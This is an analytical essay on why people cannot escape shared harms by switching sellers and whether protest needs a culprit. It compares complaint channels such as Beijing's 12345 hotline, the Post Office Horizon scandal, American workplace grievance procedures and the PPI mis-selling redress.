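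Americans who dislike the general level of prices cannot escape it by changing shops. The University of Michigan asks people every month about their finances and the economy, and combines the answers into an index of consumer sentiment. Its *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (2026) puts the index at 44.8 in May, a record low. Its *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) puts it at 46.3, down from 53.6 a year earlier, and reports that frustration over the cost of living was growing across the political spectrum. The index recovered to 55.7 in early December, although Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026) notes that people were still unhappy about living costs.

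These figures are strangely low for the state of the economy. Wolfers (2026), in *It's Not the Economy. It's Who's Running It*, notes that the index stood at about 52 in both May 1980 and the summer of 2026. In 1980, unemployment was nearly 8% and inflation was around 14%. In 2026, unemployment was about half as high and inflation about a quarter as high.

One explanation is that people object to how high prices are, while economists watch how fast they are rising. Morris (2026), in *It's the prices, stupid*, argues that people still compare prices with those of three to five years ago. If prices rise by 9%, 6%, 3% and 3% over four years, inflation has fallen by two thirds, but a basket of groceries costs 23% more than it did at the start. Krugman, in *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes*, is not fully convinced. Prices rose and sentiment fell after 2020, but the pandemic also changed many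 other things, so the argument rests on basically one observation. The Washington Examiner's *‘Vibepression’* adds that high prices do not fully explain why households are gloomier than they were during the Great Inflation of the 1960s and 1970s.

Wolfers suspects a loss of confidence in the country's leaders, since an overwhelming majority of Americans rate the government's economic policy as poor. Axios' *Americans hate the 2026 economy* (2026) mentions weak hiring and party loyalty alongside prices. The survey might also be at fault. Hsu's *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (2026) examines whether its move to web interviews in 2024 lowered the results. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) adjusts for that move and still finds sentiment fairly low. It also shows that after the November election, Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite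 direction from those of Democrats and independents. The election had hardly had time to affect grocery prices, so part of the index clearly reflects politics.

This discontent may not show up in markets, because people have kept spending. A retailer who looks only at his sales will conclude that his customers are fairly content. The US central bank has also mostly gone by the actual numbers when setting interest rates, according to Goolsbee, who heads one of its regional banks. He was interviewed about the gap between sentiment and spending in *Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on Vibes vs Data* (Scanlon, 2026). The bank's approach may have been sensible, since nobody could tell it with confidence what the gloom was about.

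### How a rival could profit from the remedy

Defenders of markets reply that a defect shared by every seller is an opportunity for anyone who can fix it. Suppose a fourth supermarket, with a better wholesaler, opens in the town. If everyone who leaves the old shops tries it and stays, it gains 300 customers in its first year and a total of about 1,230 after five years. By then each of the old shops has lost 41% of its customers, and their managers can no longer miss that something is wrong. On this view, Hirschman's customers keep switching between equally bad shops only until someone finds it worthwhile to sell better fruit.

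This answer works well for spoiled fruit, but only if the new owner has found the defect or avoided it by luck, and can buy from a different supplier. Customers must also recognise that her fruit is better. If she sold a credence good, whose quality customers cannot judge even after buying it, many would leave her as readily as they left the others, and a rival who skimped could undercut her. A newcomer also could not easily open a second clinic if doctors still had nowhere to live.

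The finance professor Jonathan Berk makthe bolder argument that consumers end up better off when the state lets anyone enter a field, even if some entrants are charlatans (Stanford GSB, 2018). He reasons that buyers who know about the charlatans will pay less, and that the extra competition pushes prices down further. Buyers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment did pay less under competition, but when competition was their only safeguard, they still earned less than if they had stayed out of the market. Spiegler's customers would not be protected either, because they do not suspect that the tips are worthless.

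Other businesses can sell the knowledge that buyers lack. Testers can try a product under controlled conditions, as the German motoring club ADAC has done with taxi rides, which a stranger to the city cannot judge. An insurer sees thousands of bills and can notice that one surgeon operates twice as often as the rest. But testers and insurers can miss a defect that every seller shares if they only compare sellers with one another. They also need an outside standard, such as last year's packet or the number of operations that doctors' families choose to have.

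Warranties are more promising because they do not require the buyer to learn anything. A mechanic who promises to repair the car again for free if it breaks down bears the cost of finding out what is wrong. In the experiment, liability combined with competition gave buyers by far their best result, though it pushed prices so low that the average seller would have earned more by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues also found that, without liability, undertreatment fell from 60% to 36% when buyers could verify their treatment, choose among sellers and recognise them later.

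But a seller can guarantee only a result that both sides can check and that he largely controls. A court cannot easily tell whether a patient is still in pain, and her recovery depends partly on what she does. No supermarket would guarantee the general price level, and the town's clinic could not safely promise a one-week wait while the health authority sets its budget.

### Harms that no customer can refuse to buy

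Exit also works only when the people harmed are customers. If the harm falls on others, sales can rise while it continues. Motorists were satisfied with leaded petrol, which made their engines run better, but the children who breathed in the lead were not customers of the oil companies. Similarly, a developer who converts flats may please every buyer, but Sandy, who lost her home in Young's example, is not his customer and cannot take her business elsewhere.

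People with little money have less influence even over the things they do buy. If a shop's poorest customers start skipping meals, its sales fall by less than if one rich family shops elsewhere. Some of what the town is losing is not sold at all, and residents cannot change a funding formula or the planning rules that keep out new houses by shopping elsewhere. They can move to another town, but if rents and waiting times are rising there too, they will only change places with people who moved for the same reason.

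## Does protest need a culprit?

People who cannot escape a decline by shopping elsewhere or moving away can still protest. But they have to agree on where to gather, whom to confront and what to ask for, and it is hard to see how they could do that without first agreeing on who is at fault.

Many sociologists who study social movements think protest needs a culprit. They use the word *frame* for a shared interpretation of events that moves people to act. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) divide framing into three tasks. In diagnostic framing, organisers identify the problem and who or what is to blame. In prognostic framing they propose a remedy, and in motivational framing they give people reasons to join in. Benford and Snow hold that a movement cannot direct its action until it has identified a source of the problem. The diagnosis also narrows the choice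 of remedies, so residents who blame their clinic's manager for long waits are unlikely to march for new houses.

The sociologist William Gamson emphasised anger. He argued that people rise up when they believe somebody has wronged them, which he called an *injustice frame*, and that vague, abstract causes "diffuse indignation and make it seem foolish". Commercio (2009), in *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action*, quotes this passage and adds that on Gamson's view the target has to be concrete but can be the wrong one. If so, residents could protest outside the council offices as easily as outside the health authority. Gamson's theory is about why people protest, not whether protesting helps them.

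Benford and Snow think he went too far in claiming that every movement has an injustice frame, since many religious and self-help movements seem to lack one. But they find such frames common in movements for political or economic change, which is the kind the town would need. Members of the same movement can still disagree about the culprit. Peace groups in the 1980s quarrelled over whether to blame the nuclear threat on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. Yet about a million people marched in New York in 1982, many of them for a freeze on new nuclear weapons, a demand consistent with most of these diagnoses. An agreed demand can therefore sometimes take the place of an agreed culprit, though the marchers did at least know that the danger came from nuclear weapons.

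### Unpaid wages in Russia

The best-known test comes from Russia in the 1990s, when many employers stopped paying wages on time. According to *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (Javeline 2003), employers owed about $10 billion at the peak of the crisis, and the arrears affected about 70% of the workforce. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1998) gave a lower figure that February, with a quarter of workers paid late, in goods or not at all. By either count, many people had an obvious grievance, yet Crowley (2000) found very few strikes for such a grim situation.

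Javeline's explanation is that Russians had too many suspects. People commonly blamed local officials and factory directors, who kept unprofitable plants open or took the money for themselves. Others blamed the central government, or the "shock therapy" reformers had used to introduce a market economy. These explanations were all plausible, and a worker whose pay was five months late had no good way to choose among them.

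Javeline argues that uncertainty about whom to blame makes protest harder. Someone who blames the president can join others who do and focus their protest on him. Someone without a definite culprit can investigate until she finds one, pick one at random, protest against several or protest without naming any. Each option takes extra effort or spreads the same effort more thinly.

*The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (2003) tested the idea on a national survey of 2,026 Russian adults from 1998, at the height of the crisis. Those who blamed specific culprits or named specific problem-solvers had protested more than those who did not. The result for problem-solvers is encouraging for the town, because people may know who could solve a problem without knowing who caused it. A national minister could pay for temporary doctors whether or not he helped cause the waits.

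Javeline also studied political entrepreneurs, her term for people who try to mobilise others. Their efforts made more difference to people whose blame was vague than to people who already had a culprit. People who don't know the cause of their problems therefore depend more on whoever organises them. A good organiser can investigate the cause for them, but others may blame whichever culprit suits their own campaign.

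The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether blame led to protest or protest led to blame. Suppose 1,000 workers blame someone specific and 1,000 do not, and 10% of each group goes to a rally. Blame has then had no effect on who protests. But speeches at the rally persuade half of the 100 protesters who blamed no one specific that the governor is at fault. A researcher who surveys everyone afterwards will find that 14% of the 1,050 people who now blame someone specific protested, compared with 5% of the other 950. She could easily conclude that having a culprit nearly triples the chance of protesting. Javeline discusses this feedback in her book, but only surveying the same people before and after a protest could properly separate the two effects.

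Workers may also have stayed at home because they had little power. Green Left's *Russian labour's autumn of discontent* describes a national strike by air traffic controllers over unpaid wages and cuts to their leave. The strike affected about 50 airports, and aviation chiefs gave in within an hour. Few other workers could do so much damage so quickly, and a strike at a factory that cannot sell its goods hardly hurts the owner. Javeline tested economic, organisational, psychological and cultural explanations for Russians' passivity and found many of them inadequate. Still, the controllers had a clear opponent and great leverage, so their success fits her explanation and the one about power equally well.

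### A clear culprit and no remedy

Commercio applied Javeline's argument to Russians who became minorities in two new states after the Soviet Union broke up. In Kyrgyzstan, individual managers favoured Kyrgyz applicants and employees, but the government was fairly accommodating and nobody could point to one decision behind the discrimination. Organisations representing Russians worked quietly with the authorities. In Latvia, Russians resented laws on citizenship, language and education, and everyone knew the government was responsible for them.

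One of those laws required state schools for minorities to teach 60% of classroom hours in Latvian. About 10,000 people protested against it in May 2003 and 50,000 on 1 May 2004, and activists went on hunger strike that summer. The government neither suppressed the protests nor made concessions. The rule took effect on 1 September, and the protesters soon gave up.

The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of blame. Latvian Russians had also blamed the government for years without marching in such numbers, and Commercio thinks they also needed to fear for their language and have some hope of success. But the protesters had identified the responsible institution and asked for a definite remedy. They plainly lacked the power to stop the government from ignoring them.

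### The yellow vests

In France, protesters with a much vaguer complaint won far more. The *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, took their name from the safety jackets that French drivers must carry. Moreau (2026), in *Priscillia Ludosky, figure du mouvement des Gilets jaunes*, interviews Ludosky, whose petition about fuel prices helped to start the movement in 2018. Diesel had risen by about 23% in a year, to €1.51 a litre. A tax increase in January 2018 accounted for 7.6 cents of the rise, or a little over a quarter, and most of the rest came from the world oil market. The government planned to add another 6.5 cents of tax in January 2019.

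French protesters could not change the world price of oil, but their government could cancel a planned increase in fuel tax. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts across the country to protest against the increase. Within weeks, their demands also covered wages, pensions, rural services, the return of the wealth tax and the right of citizens to call referendums. They had no recognised leaders and never agreed on why life had become harder.

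The government dropped the planned fuel tax rise in early December. On 10 December President Emmanuel Macron promised workers on the minimum wage €100 more a month, mostly through a state benefit, along with tax-free overtime and lower charges for many pensioners. The concessions cost about €10 billion. Cancelling the tax rise, which had prompted the protests, saved €6.50 a month for a protester who burned 100 litres of diesel. If she also earned the minimum wage and qualified for the full increase, she gained about fifteen times as much from that increase as from the cancellation.

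This is good evidence for the view that pressure works without a diagnosis. Ministers faced a crowd with dozens of complaints and responded with money, which would help with most of them. They did not have to find out why people were short of it, but the package did nothing about the distances that rural residents had to drive. Cancelling the tax rise also weakened a measure that France had meant to reduce carbon emissions, and the rate stayed frozen for years afterwards. The protests show that a target can be much narrower than the grievance, but not that people will march without a target, because the yellow vests had a trigger and a president to be angry with.

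It is less clear how much the money calmed people. The interior ministry's count of protesters fell to 66,000 on 15 December, five days after Macron's speech. But it had already halved before he spoke, and it was back up to 84,000 by mid-January.

### The Grand Débat and the grievance books

In January 2019 Macron opened a two-month national consultation, the *Grand Débat*. People could attend local meetings, answer questions online or write in grievance books at their town halls. Mayors had opened some of these books before the consultation began. The government chose the questions. It asked which taxes to cut first, for example, but Macron had already refused to restore the wealth tax, which many protesters wanted back.

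People sent in nearly two million contributions online, far more than officials could read. The polling firm OpinionWay and the text-analysis company Qwam used software to sort the answers by theme, and the government presented results in April, less than a month after the consultation closed. Such software can count how many people mention roads or taxes, but because the participants had chosen to take part, the counts could not show how common a view was in the country.

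Counting themes can also lose the most useful part of a complaint. CNRS Le journal's *Cahiers de doléances* reproduces an entry by someone fed up with rural life, who wrote that road maintenance now fell almost entirely on communes (the smallest French local authorities) whose budgets kept shrinking. The entry offers a theory of why the roads are bad, which someone could check against the communes' accounts. If software files it under "roads" with a thousand complaints about potholes, that theory is lost. An investigator would have wanted to collect such theories and test them.

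Macron was due to announce his conclusions from the consultation on the evening of 15 April, but postponed the announcement when the cathedral of Notre-Dame caught fire. Ten days later he announced €5 billion in income tax cuts, restored the link between smaller pensions and inflation, and promised that no school or hospital would close before 2022 without the mayor's consent. Labo de l'ESS (2026), a French think tank on the social economy, is therefore too harsh when it writes that the whole exercise was simply abandoned after the fire. These measures gave people practical benefits, but it is harder to say what the consultation contributed to them, because Macron had favoured lower taxes before it began.

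The protests also led to a more serious inquiry, in which 150 citizens chosen by lot spent months questioning experts and drafting proposals for fair ways to cut carbon emissions. But nobody asked a similar body to find out why so many people could no longer live on their wages or reach a doctor.

The handwritten books fared worst. Macron had promised to publish them, according to a deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale. Two years after the consultation, the left-wing deputy Coquerel complained in *Cahiers de doléances* that 800,000 pages were lying in local archives and that citizens could not get a date for seeing them. He also reported a growing suspicion that the debate had been a diversion to weaken the movement. In March 2025 the deputies voted unanimously for publication, according to CESE (2025), a state advisory council, and the government opened the archives to everyone that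 April. According to DITP's *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand Débat national* (2026), researchers will use AI to transcribe some 20,000 books, in which more than 200,000 people wrote, then remove personal details and put the text online by 2027.

People had written about their health, their debts and their neighbours, so protecting those details was a legitimate reason for caution, but it does not explain a delay of eight years. In the Gironde, volunteers and two academics transcribed 1,996 of the grievances and were presenting first results by spring 2022. Whatever the government intended, this part of its response, unlike the money, was absorption, because people filled the books with complaints while the movement was strong and outsiders could not easily study them until long after it had faded.

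### The return of 2026

Yellow vest protests resumed in France this autumn. Topalidou (2026), in *'Yellow vest' protests to return to France this weekend*, counted 761 actions planned for 17 October over the cost of living, fuel prices and public services. In Paris, a trade union march and a student march merged into one demonstration. Euronews' *'We are here to help,' say yellow vests on joining student protests* (2026) describes it as demanding government remedies for several crises at once.

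*Avec la tête froide* (Haddad, 2026) reports that this time ministers were already offering concrete responses on fuel, purchasing power and schools two days before the crowds gathered, hoping to keep the different groups apart. A week later 35,000 people turned out, down by almost half, according to *October 24 protest* (Topalidou, 2026).

The yellow vest organisers were still working out what to ask for. On the movement's website, 17 octobre gilet jaune's *Acte IV, samedi 7 novembre* (2026) called on local assemblies to draw up the demands of every group involved. If the government did not meet all of them, Macron and his ministers would have to go. By 21 November, according to franceinfo's *Face à l'essoufflement du mouvement*, the protests were losing momentum and some yellow vests wanted to try other methods.

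The lack of one clear demand may have hurt the later protests, as framing theory would predict. In 2018 the government could visibly give in on the fuel tax, but the later protesters had not yet drawn up a list of demands that a minister could meet. The early concessions may have mattered more, though, and the first movement also lost half its crowd within three weeks, despite its clear trigger.

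### Occupy and the 1 per cent

Occupy Wall Street was even less tied to specific demands than the yellow vests. In September 2011, three years after the financial crisis, protesters set up camp in a park in New York's financial district, and similar camps soon appeared in other cities. They spoke for "the 99%" against the richest 1%, but the New York camp never settled on an official list of demands. Some occupiers thought a list would divide them, or let politicians grant one small item and ignore the rest. Police cleared the park after two months.

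The camps did attract attention. Politico found the phrase "income inequality" in American news reports about 90 times in the week before the occupation and almost 500 times in a week that autumn. The camps probably caused much of this increase, because it came so soon after they appeared. That December, the Pew Research Center found that 66% of Americans saw strong conflicts between rich and poor, up from 47% in 2009. This is weaker evidence of the camps' influence, because two years of high unemployment could have changed opinion on its own.

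Occupy's effect on policy is harder to find. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, had opposed extending a temporary tax on high incomes. In December 2011, after protesters had spent weeks calling him "Governor 1%", he agreed to new, higher rates for the state's top earners, though he also had a budget gap to fill. Occupy's most plausible success came where protesters could press one official about one tax that was about to expire. Nobody can point to a comparable change in how the United States regulates its banks.

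"The 1%" is also an odd culprit. It is concrete enough to be angry with, as Gamson would require, but it includes surgeons and shop owners who had nothing to do with the financial crisis, and naming it does not show which rule to change.

### What a town could march for

Residents who do not know why their clinic's waits have grown could still march for relief. They could ask any official with the money for temporary doctors or a free bus to a clinic with shorter waits. The yellow vests obtained relief in under four weeks. Relief would not stop the clinic's waits from growing, though, and the residents might have to march again when the money ran out.

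They could also demand an inquiry, the only request that makes more sense the less they know. The health authority could publish its staffing figures and funding formula, and give outside investigators access to the rest of its records. But in France's Grand Débat, the government chose the questions, commissioned the analysis and kept the books. The town's residents would do better to insist on independent investigators, open records and a date for the findings while they are still protesting, because officials have much less reason to agree once people have gone home. That bargaining power depends on officials having something to fear from a crowd, so automated policing could remove it even if residents knew exactly what was wrong.

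Marching cannot show protesters whether the cause is the funding formula, the housing shortage or something nobody has thought of. If they win a new formula and the waits keep growing, the organisers will have to persuade the same people to march again for a different theory. Voters can correct a bad guess at the next election, which will be held even if they are tired, but protesters have no scheduled second chance. Turnout at French protests suggests that they may have only a few weeks to guess right.

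## Complaint channels that absorbed grievances, and some that did not

A complaints office stays open after a protest ends, and people can use it without agreeing on who or what is to blame. The outcome depends on the office's staff and the people they answer to. Complaint systems in China, Britain and the United States, all run mainly by people rather than AI, have had very different results. They can be compared by who complained, what the channel did with the complaints, whether the source of the harm changed, and how long that took.

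### Petitions and hotlines in China

Chinese citizens can take grievances about seized land, unpaid wages or demolished homes to government petition offices, and those who get nowhere locally sometimes travel to Beijing. In 2004 the sociologist Yu Jianrong reported that about two in a thousand of the petitioners he had surveyed there had got their problems solved. This makes the system look worse than it was, because people whose problems were solved had probably gone home. But local officials had a reason to stop people from petitioning, because until 2013 the central government ranked regions by how many of their residents came to the capital to complain. Some officials sent men to intercept them.

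Protesters who stayed in their home areas could do better. For *The Power of Instability* (2013), the sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang did fieldwork among local officials in Beijing and Shenzhen whose job was to keep the peace. Some officials bought off protesters with cash. Others steered them into mediation, petitions and lawsuits, where protesters had to follow official procedures and often ran out of energy. Chinese governments had made economic concessions to protesters before, but Lee's *State & Social Protest* (2014) describes a change from concessions ordered by leaders to constant bargaining on the spot.

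Unpaid workers may do quite well out of such a bargain. But if officials pay them from public funds, the employer learns only that someone else will pay his debts. The payment also depends on how much trouble the workers can cause. According to a popular Chinese saying, a big disturbance gets a big solution, a small one gets a small solution, and no disturbance gets none. People who have a vague grievance and cannot gather a crowd therefore have little bargaining power.

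Beijing's telephone hotline, 12345, gives local officials a different incentive from the old rankings. A call counts against them if they fail to deal with it, whereas a petition counted against them as soon as someone took it to the capital. Since January 2019, operators have passed complaints straight to township-level offices, which have seven working days to resolve them instead of 15 (China Daily, *No delay on public complaints a hot topic for Beijing govt session*). The city judges each office by its response rate, resolution rate and callers' satisfaction (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). In 2022 it compared 343 streets and towns 12 times (China Daily, *Immediate response to complaints*, 2023).

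Beijing's 12345 hotline received about 7 million calls in 2019 and 24.2 million requests in 2024, more than one for each resident, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). These totals include questions and suggestions as well as complaints. A city official claimed in Beijing Municipal Government's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024) that the resolution rate had risen from 53% to 97% in six years, and satisfaction from 65% to 97.3%.

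The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the hotline handled 180 million complaints in seven years "with a resolution rate of 97.3%". That cannot be the average for the whole period, because the rate was far lower at the start and had reached only 96.7% in 2024. China Daily gave 64.61% as the starting rate for both resolution and satisfaction, so it probably printed the satisfaction figure twice.

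Some of the improvement is surely real. A caller whose heating has failed can tell whether it is working again, and her local office now has half as long to repair it. Each year since 2021, the city has also chosen several recurring problems, such as flats whose owners never received title deeds, and told its departments to tackle them citywide. This comes much closer to changing a source of harm than paying off one crowd at a time.

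However, the government produces the figures used to judge its own officials. Suppose an office has 500 rated complaints in a month and a resolution rate of 97%, which leaves 15 failures. If five of those callers change their answers, the rate rises to 98%, and if most offices score this high, one point may move the office up many places in the ranking. The office can get those callers to change their answers by solving their problems or by pleading with them, and the published rate doesn't show which it did. When a problem is beyond the office's control, pleading is the only option.

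The hotline also works best for people who know roughly what is wrong. An operator has to assign each request to an office, which is easy for a broken street light but impossible for a complaint that rents, waiting times and job prospects have all been getting worse.

### The Post Office and its faulty software

Most British post offices are small branches that sub-postmasters run under contract, often inside a shop. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system that became the responsibility of the technology company Fujitsu. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of his findings, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), that Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened. Some of the developer's employees knew this before the system reached the branches, he found, and Post Office staff,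 some of them senior, also knew or should have known. But the Post Office kept insisting the data were accurate and made sub-postmasters repay the apparent losses.

Alan Bates had worked with electronic tills before he took over a branch in Llandudno, Wales. In December 2000, about ten weeks after Horizon arrived, it showed a shortfall of more than £6,000. Bates (2024), in *First Witness Statement of Alan Bates*, describes searching through till-paper printouts many metres long. He traced about £5,000 to deposits that the system had recorded twice, but he could not access the data that might have explained the rest.

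Bates and his assistants rang the Post Office helpline 507 times in less than four years, including 85 calls about Horizon and balancing the accounts. Different staff gave different answers, and he could not get back to the person who had handled his last enquiry. In March 2002 the Post Office wrote off his shortfall without giving a reason. It explained its slow reply by saying it had needed a consistent response to "all such cases". Mr Justice Fraser (2019) later pointed out in *Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”* that this can only sensibly mean there were other cases. In August 2003 the Post Office gave Bates three months' notice, again without a reason.

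Others believed that only they had trouble balancing the accounts. Martin Griffiths, a sub-postmaster in Ellesmere Port, got that impression from the helpline, according to his family, and many sub-postmasters told Williams the same about their own calls. Griffiths became so depressed that he did not respond when his sister told him about other cases, and he took his own life in 2013. Jacqueline McDonald's branch near Banbury made 256 calls about transactions and balancing before auditors arrived in 2008. The Post Office demanded more than £93,000 from her, and a court sentenced her to 18 months in prison. Williams thinks courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

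The helpline therefore received much evidence about the fault, but the people who needed it could not see it. They did not get it from one another either. Carol Edmondson, who estimated that she had paid about £30,000 to cover shortfalls, told a 2022 hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that colleagues at meetings of their federation also had bad balances, but that they never found out why.

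An example shows what they were missing. Suppose 2% of branches have an unexplained shortfall in a normal week. A sub-postmaster who has one learns little about its cause, since a careless assistant, a thief and a software fault would all produce the same figure. But if an investigator picks 50 branches at random after a software update and finds shortfalls at ten of them, carelessness and theft become very poor explanations. The investigator would expect one shortfall, and if branches go wrong independently, chance would produce ten or more in about one in 20 million such samples.

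Her random choice of branches matters because a campaign group attracts people who have shortfalls. Its membership can prove that a victim is not alone, but not how common the problem is. Measuring that requires the records of branches where nobody complained, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

Bates began looking for other victims in 2003, when he set up a website. In 2004 he wrote to the trade magazine Computer Weekly. In May 2009 the magazine published several cases together for the first time, and MPs then began to ask questions, according to Computer Weekly. That November Bates and a few others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. They had no funding, took decisions by a show of hands and brought food to their meetings.

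Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. In an interim report the next year, they described two defects that had affected 76 branches but said they had so far found no evidence of a system-wide problem. Bates blames the Post Office for hindering their work, partly through how it handled the disclosure of documents. The investigators could pool cases and request records but had no power to compel their release.

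About 555 people then sued together, and in March 2017 a court allowed them to proceed as a group. The Post Office argued that no common theme connected their claims. The judge, Fraser, refused to treat the lawsuit as some 550 unrelated claims, because that would have defeated the purpose of suing as a group. Both sides had to disclose documents, and the claimants' computer expert could study Fujitsu's records of known errors. Fraser found in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (December 2019) that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

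The claimants got that judgment 19 years after Bates's first shortfall, but less than three years after the order that let them sue as a group. The shorter figure slightly understates how long the court route took, because campaigners had first spent a decade gathering the people and money for it. Still, the lawsuit produced Fujitsu's error records, which calls to the helpline would not have done.

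The court established the cause but did not put everything right. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Appeal judges began to quash convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. In 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). Branches still use a version of Horizon, and Williams is no longer sure it is as robust as he had assumed.

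Even an investigator with legal powers can be slow. The inquiry has published 788 witness statements and held 226 days of hearings. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the other five volumes of his report, which will explain who knew what and when, were still some months away. He has to warn everyone he intends to criticise and give them time to respond.

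### Grievance procedures in American firms

The Post Office failed to persuade the judge that its own processes had dealt with the problem, but American employers have often been more successful in court. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify how firms had to comply. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (1990) followed the personnel practices of 52 organisations and found that formal grievance procedures for non-union workers spread after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and adopting a procedure was a visible way to respond.

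A worker who uses such a procedure takes her complaint to the organisation it is about. Lauren Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed the people who handled these complaints, and reported in 1993 that the handlers tended to recast discrimination as poor management or a clash of personalities. They might then move the worker to another department or advise her boss on his manner. Either may be what she wants, but both responses treat her case as a private difficulty. If the firm handles every case in confidence, five women who have complained about the same manager may each think she is the only one.

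Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a procedure as evidence that a firm obeyed the law. They call this *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up shaping what counts as compliance. In 1998 the Supreme Court made procedures part of a formal defence in some harassment cases. If a supervisor has harassed a worker but not sacked or demoted her, the employer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care and that she unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

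*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found, in a sample from the same period, that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of such procedures without examining them. The procedures may not have decided all these cases. A judge who already finds a claim weak may mention the firm's grievance policy as one more reason to dismiss it. Firms with good procedures may also discriminate less, and so deserve to win more often. But a judge can tell a good procedure from a bad one only by looking at how it works, which these judges had not done.

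A 2019 article by the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, covering 805 companies over 32 years, gives some evidence about whether the harm itself changed. They reasoned that women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so a programme that reduces harassment should be followed by a rise in the number of women managers. The number fell after firms introduced harassment grievance procedures and rose after they trained managers to notice trouble and step in. This measure is indirect, and many other things affect who becomes a manager, but it gives no sign that the procedures courts relied on had removed the problem.

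### Payment protection insurance

British regulators handled a different set of complaints much better. Over many years, banks and other lenders sold tens of millions of payment protection insurance (PPI) policies alongside loans and credit cards, to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost her job. Many buyers could never have claimed on their policies, for example because they were self-employed, and some did not know they had bought one. Most of the people who lost money could not complain because they had not noticed any harm.

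The charity Citizens Advice could see a pattern because people brought their debts and loan papers to its offices across the country. In September 2005 it made a *super-complaint* about payment protection insurance (PPI). Certain consumer bodies can use this procedure to raise a problem with a whole market, and the authorities must reply within 90 days. Individual customers were also taking their cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms. It received about 10,700 PPI complaints in the year to March 2008.

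In the summer of 2008 the ombudsman, which had been deciding these cases one by one, also asked the industry's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, to deal with the problem as a whole. In 2009 the regulator got lenders to stop selling the most criticised kind of policy, in which the customer borrowed the entire premium at the start, with personal loans. In 2010 it told firms to look for the root causes of complaints and to consider customers who had never complained. The banks challenged this in court and lost in April 2011. A year later, new competition rules stopped lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. Firms eventually paid back more than £38 billion.

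As the complaint formula allows, complaints soared after the bad sales stopped, when lenders were doing very little new harm. The ombudsman received about 379,000 in the year to March 2013, 35 times as many as five years earlier, because customers had learned that they could have lost money and that complaining might get it back.

The remedy was slow and in some ways wasteful. Six and a half years passed between the super-complaint and the ban on selling the insurance with the loan, and claims companies took a share of many customers' compensation. The case was much easier than the town's because each customer had a contract with a named lender, and the authorities could stop a particular kind of sale without working out why a whole system was in decline.

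### What separated the outcomes

The table compares the channels on four features that might explain their results.

| Channel | Independent | Pooled cases | Could compel records | Published repeat complaints | Change at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with protesters in China | No | Only those in the crowd | No | No | Rarely |
| Beijing's hotline | No | Yes, inside the government | Yes, from the city's own offices | Not in its headline rates | For many local faults, often within days |
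| Post Office helpline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sub-postmasters' lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cause established in under 3 years |
| American grievance procedures | No | Rarely | No | No | Little sign of it over decades |
| PPI ombudsman and regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | New sales rules within 6½ years |

Pooling their complaints ended the sub-postmasters' isolation but did not by itself resolve the complaints. Members of their federation had compared bad balances for years, but the federation did not pursue the cause. Fraser found that the Post Office effectively controlled it. France's grievance books also brought together hundreds of thousands of complaints, but they were of little use while outsiders could hardly read them. The sub-postmasters won once they had brought all their cases before someone independent of the Post Office who could make it produce its records.

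Beijing's hotline is an exception to the rule that a complaint channel has to be independent. It gets street lights mended because the city's leaders want them mended and can punish a township office that fails. A channel like this can work well against junior officials, but it is much less likely to work when a decision by the leaders who run it caused the problem. For example, a resident of the town who rang the health authority to complain about its own funding formula would be unlikely to get the formula changed.

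There is least evidence for publishing repeat complaints, because none of these channels quite did so. The Financial Ombudsman Service came closest in 2009, when it began to publish the number of complaints about each large firm. A count of repeats would reveal recurring faults that resolution rates miss. Suppose two districts each receive 1,000 complaints about broken lifts in a year and repair the lift within a week in 97% of cases. In the first district, 1,000 lifts each failed once. In the second, 100 lifts each failed ten times, which shows that the repairs are not fixing the underlying cause, perhaps a bad maintenance contract or a faulty part.

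There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed. The two successes also had advantages that the table leaves out. Both concerned a particular product from identifiable companies, and the sub-postmasters had Bates, who spent 30 to 40 hours a week on the campaign from 2009. Horizon is famous because the victims eventually won, and there may be other helplines whose callers each still believe they are the only one with the problem.

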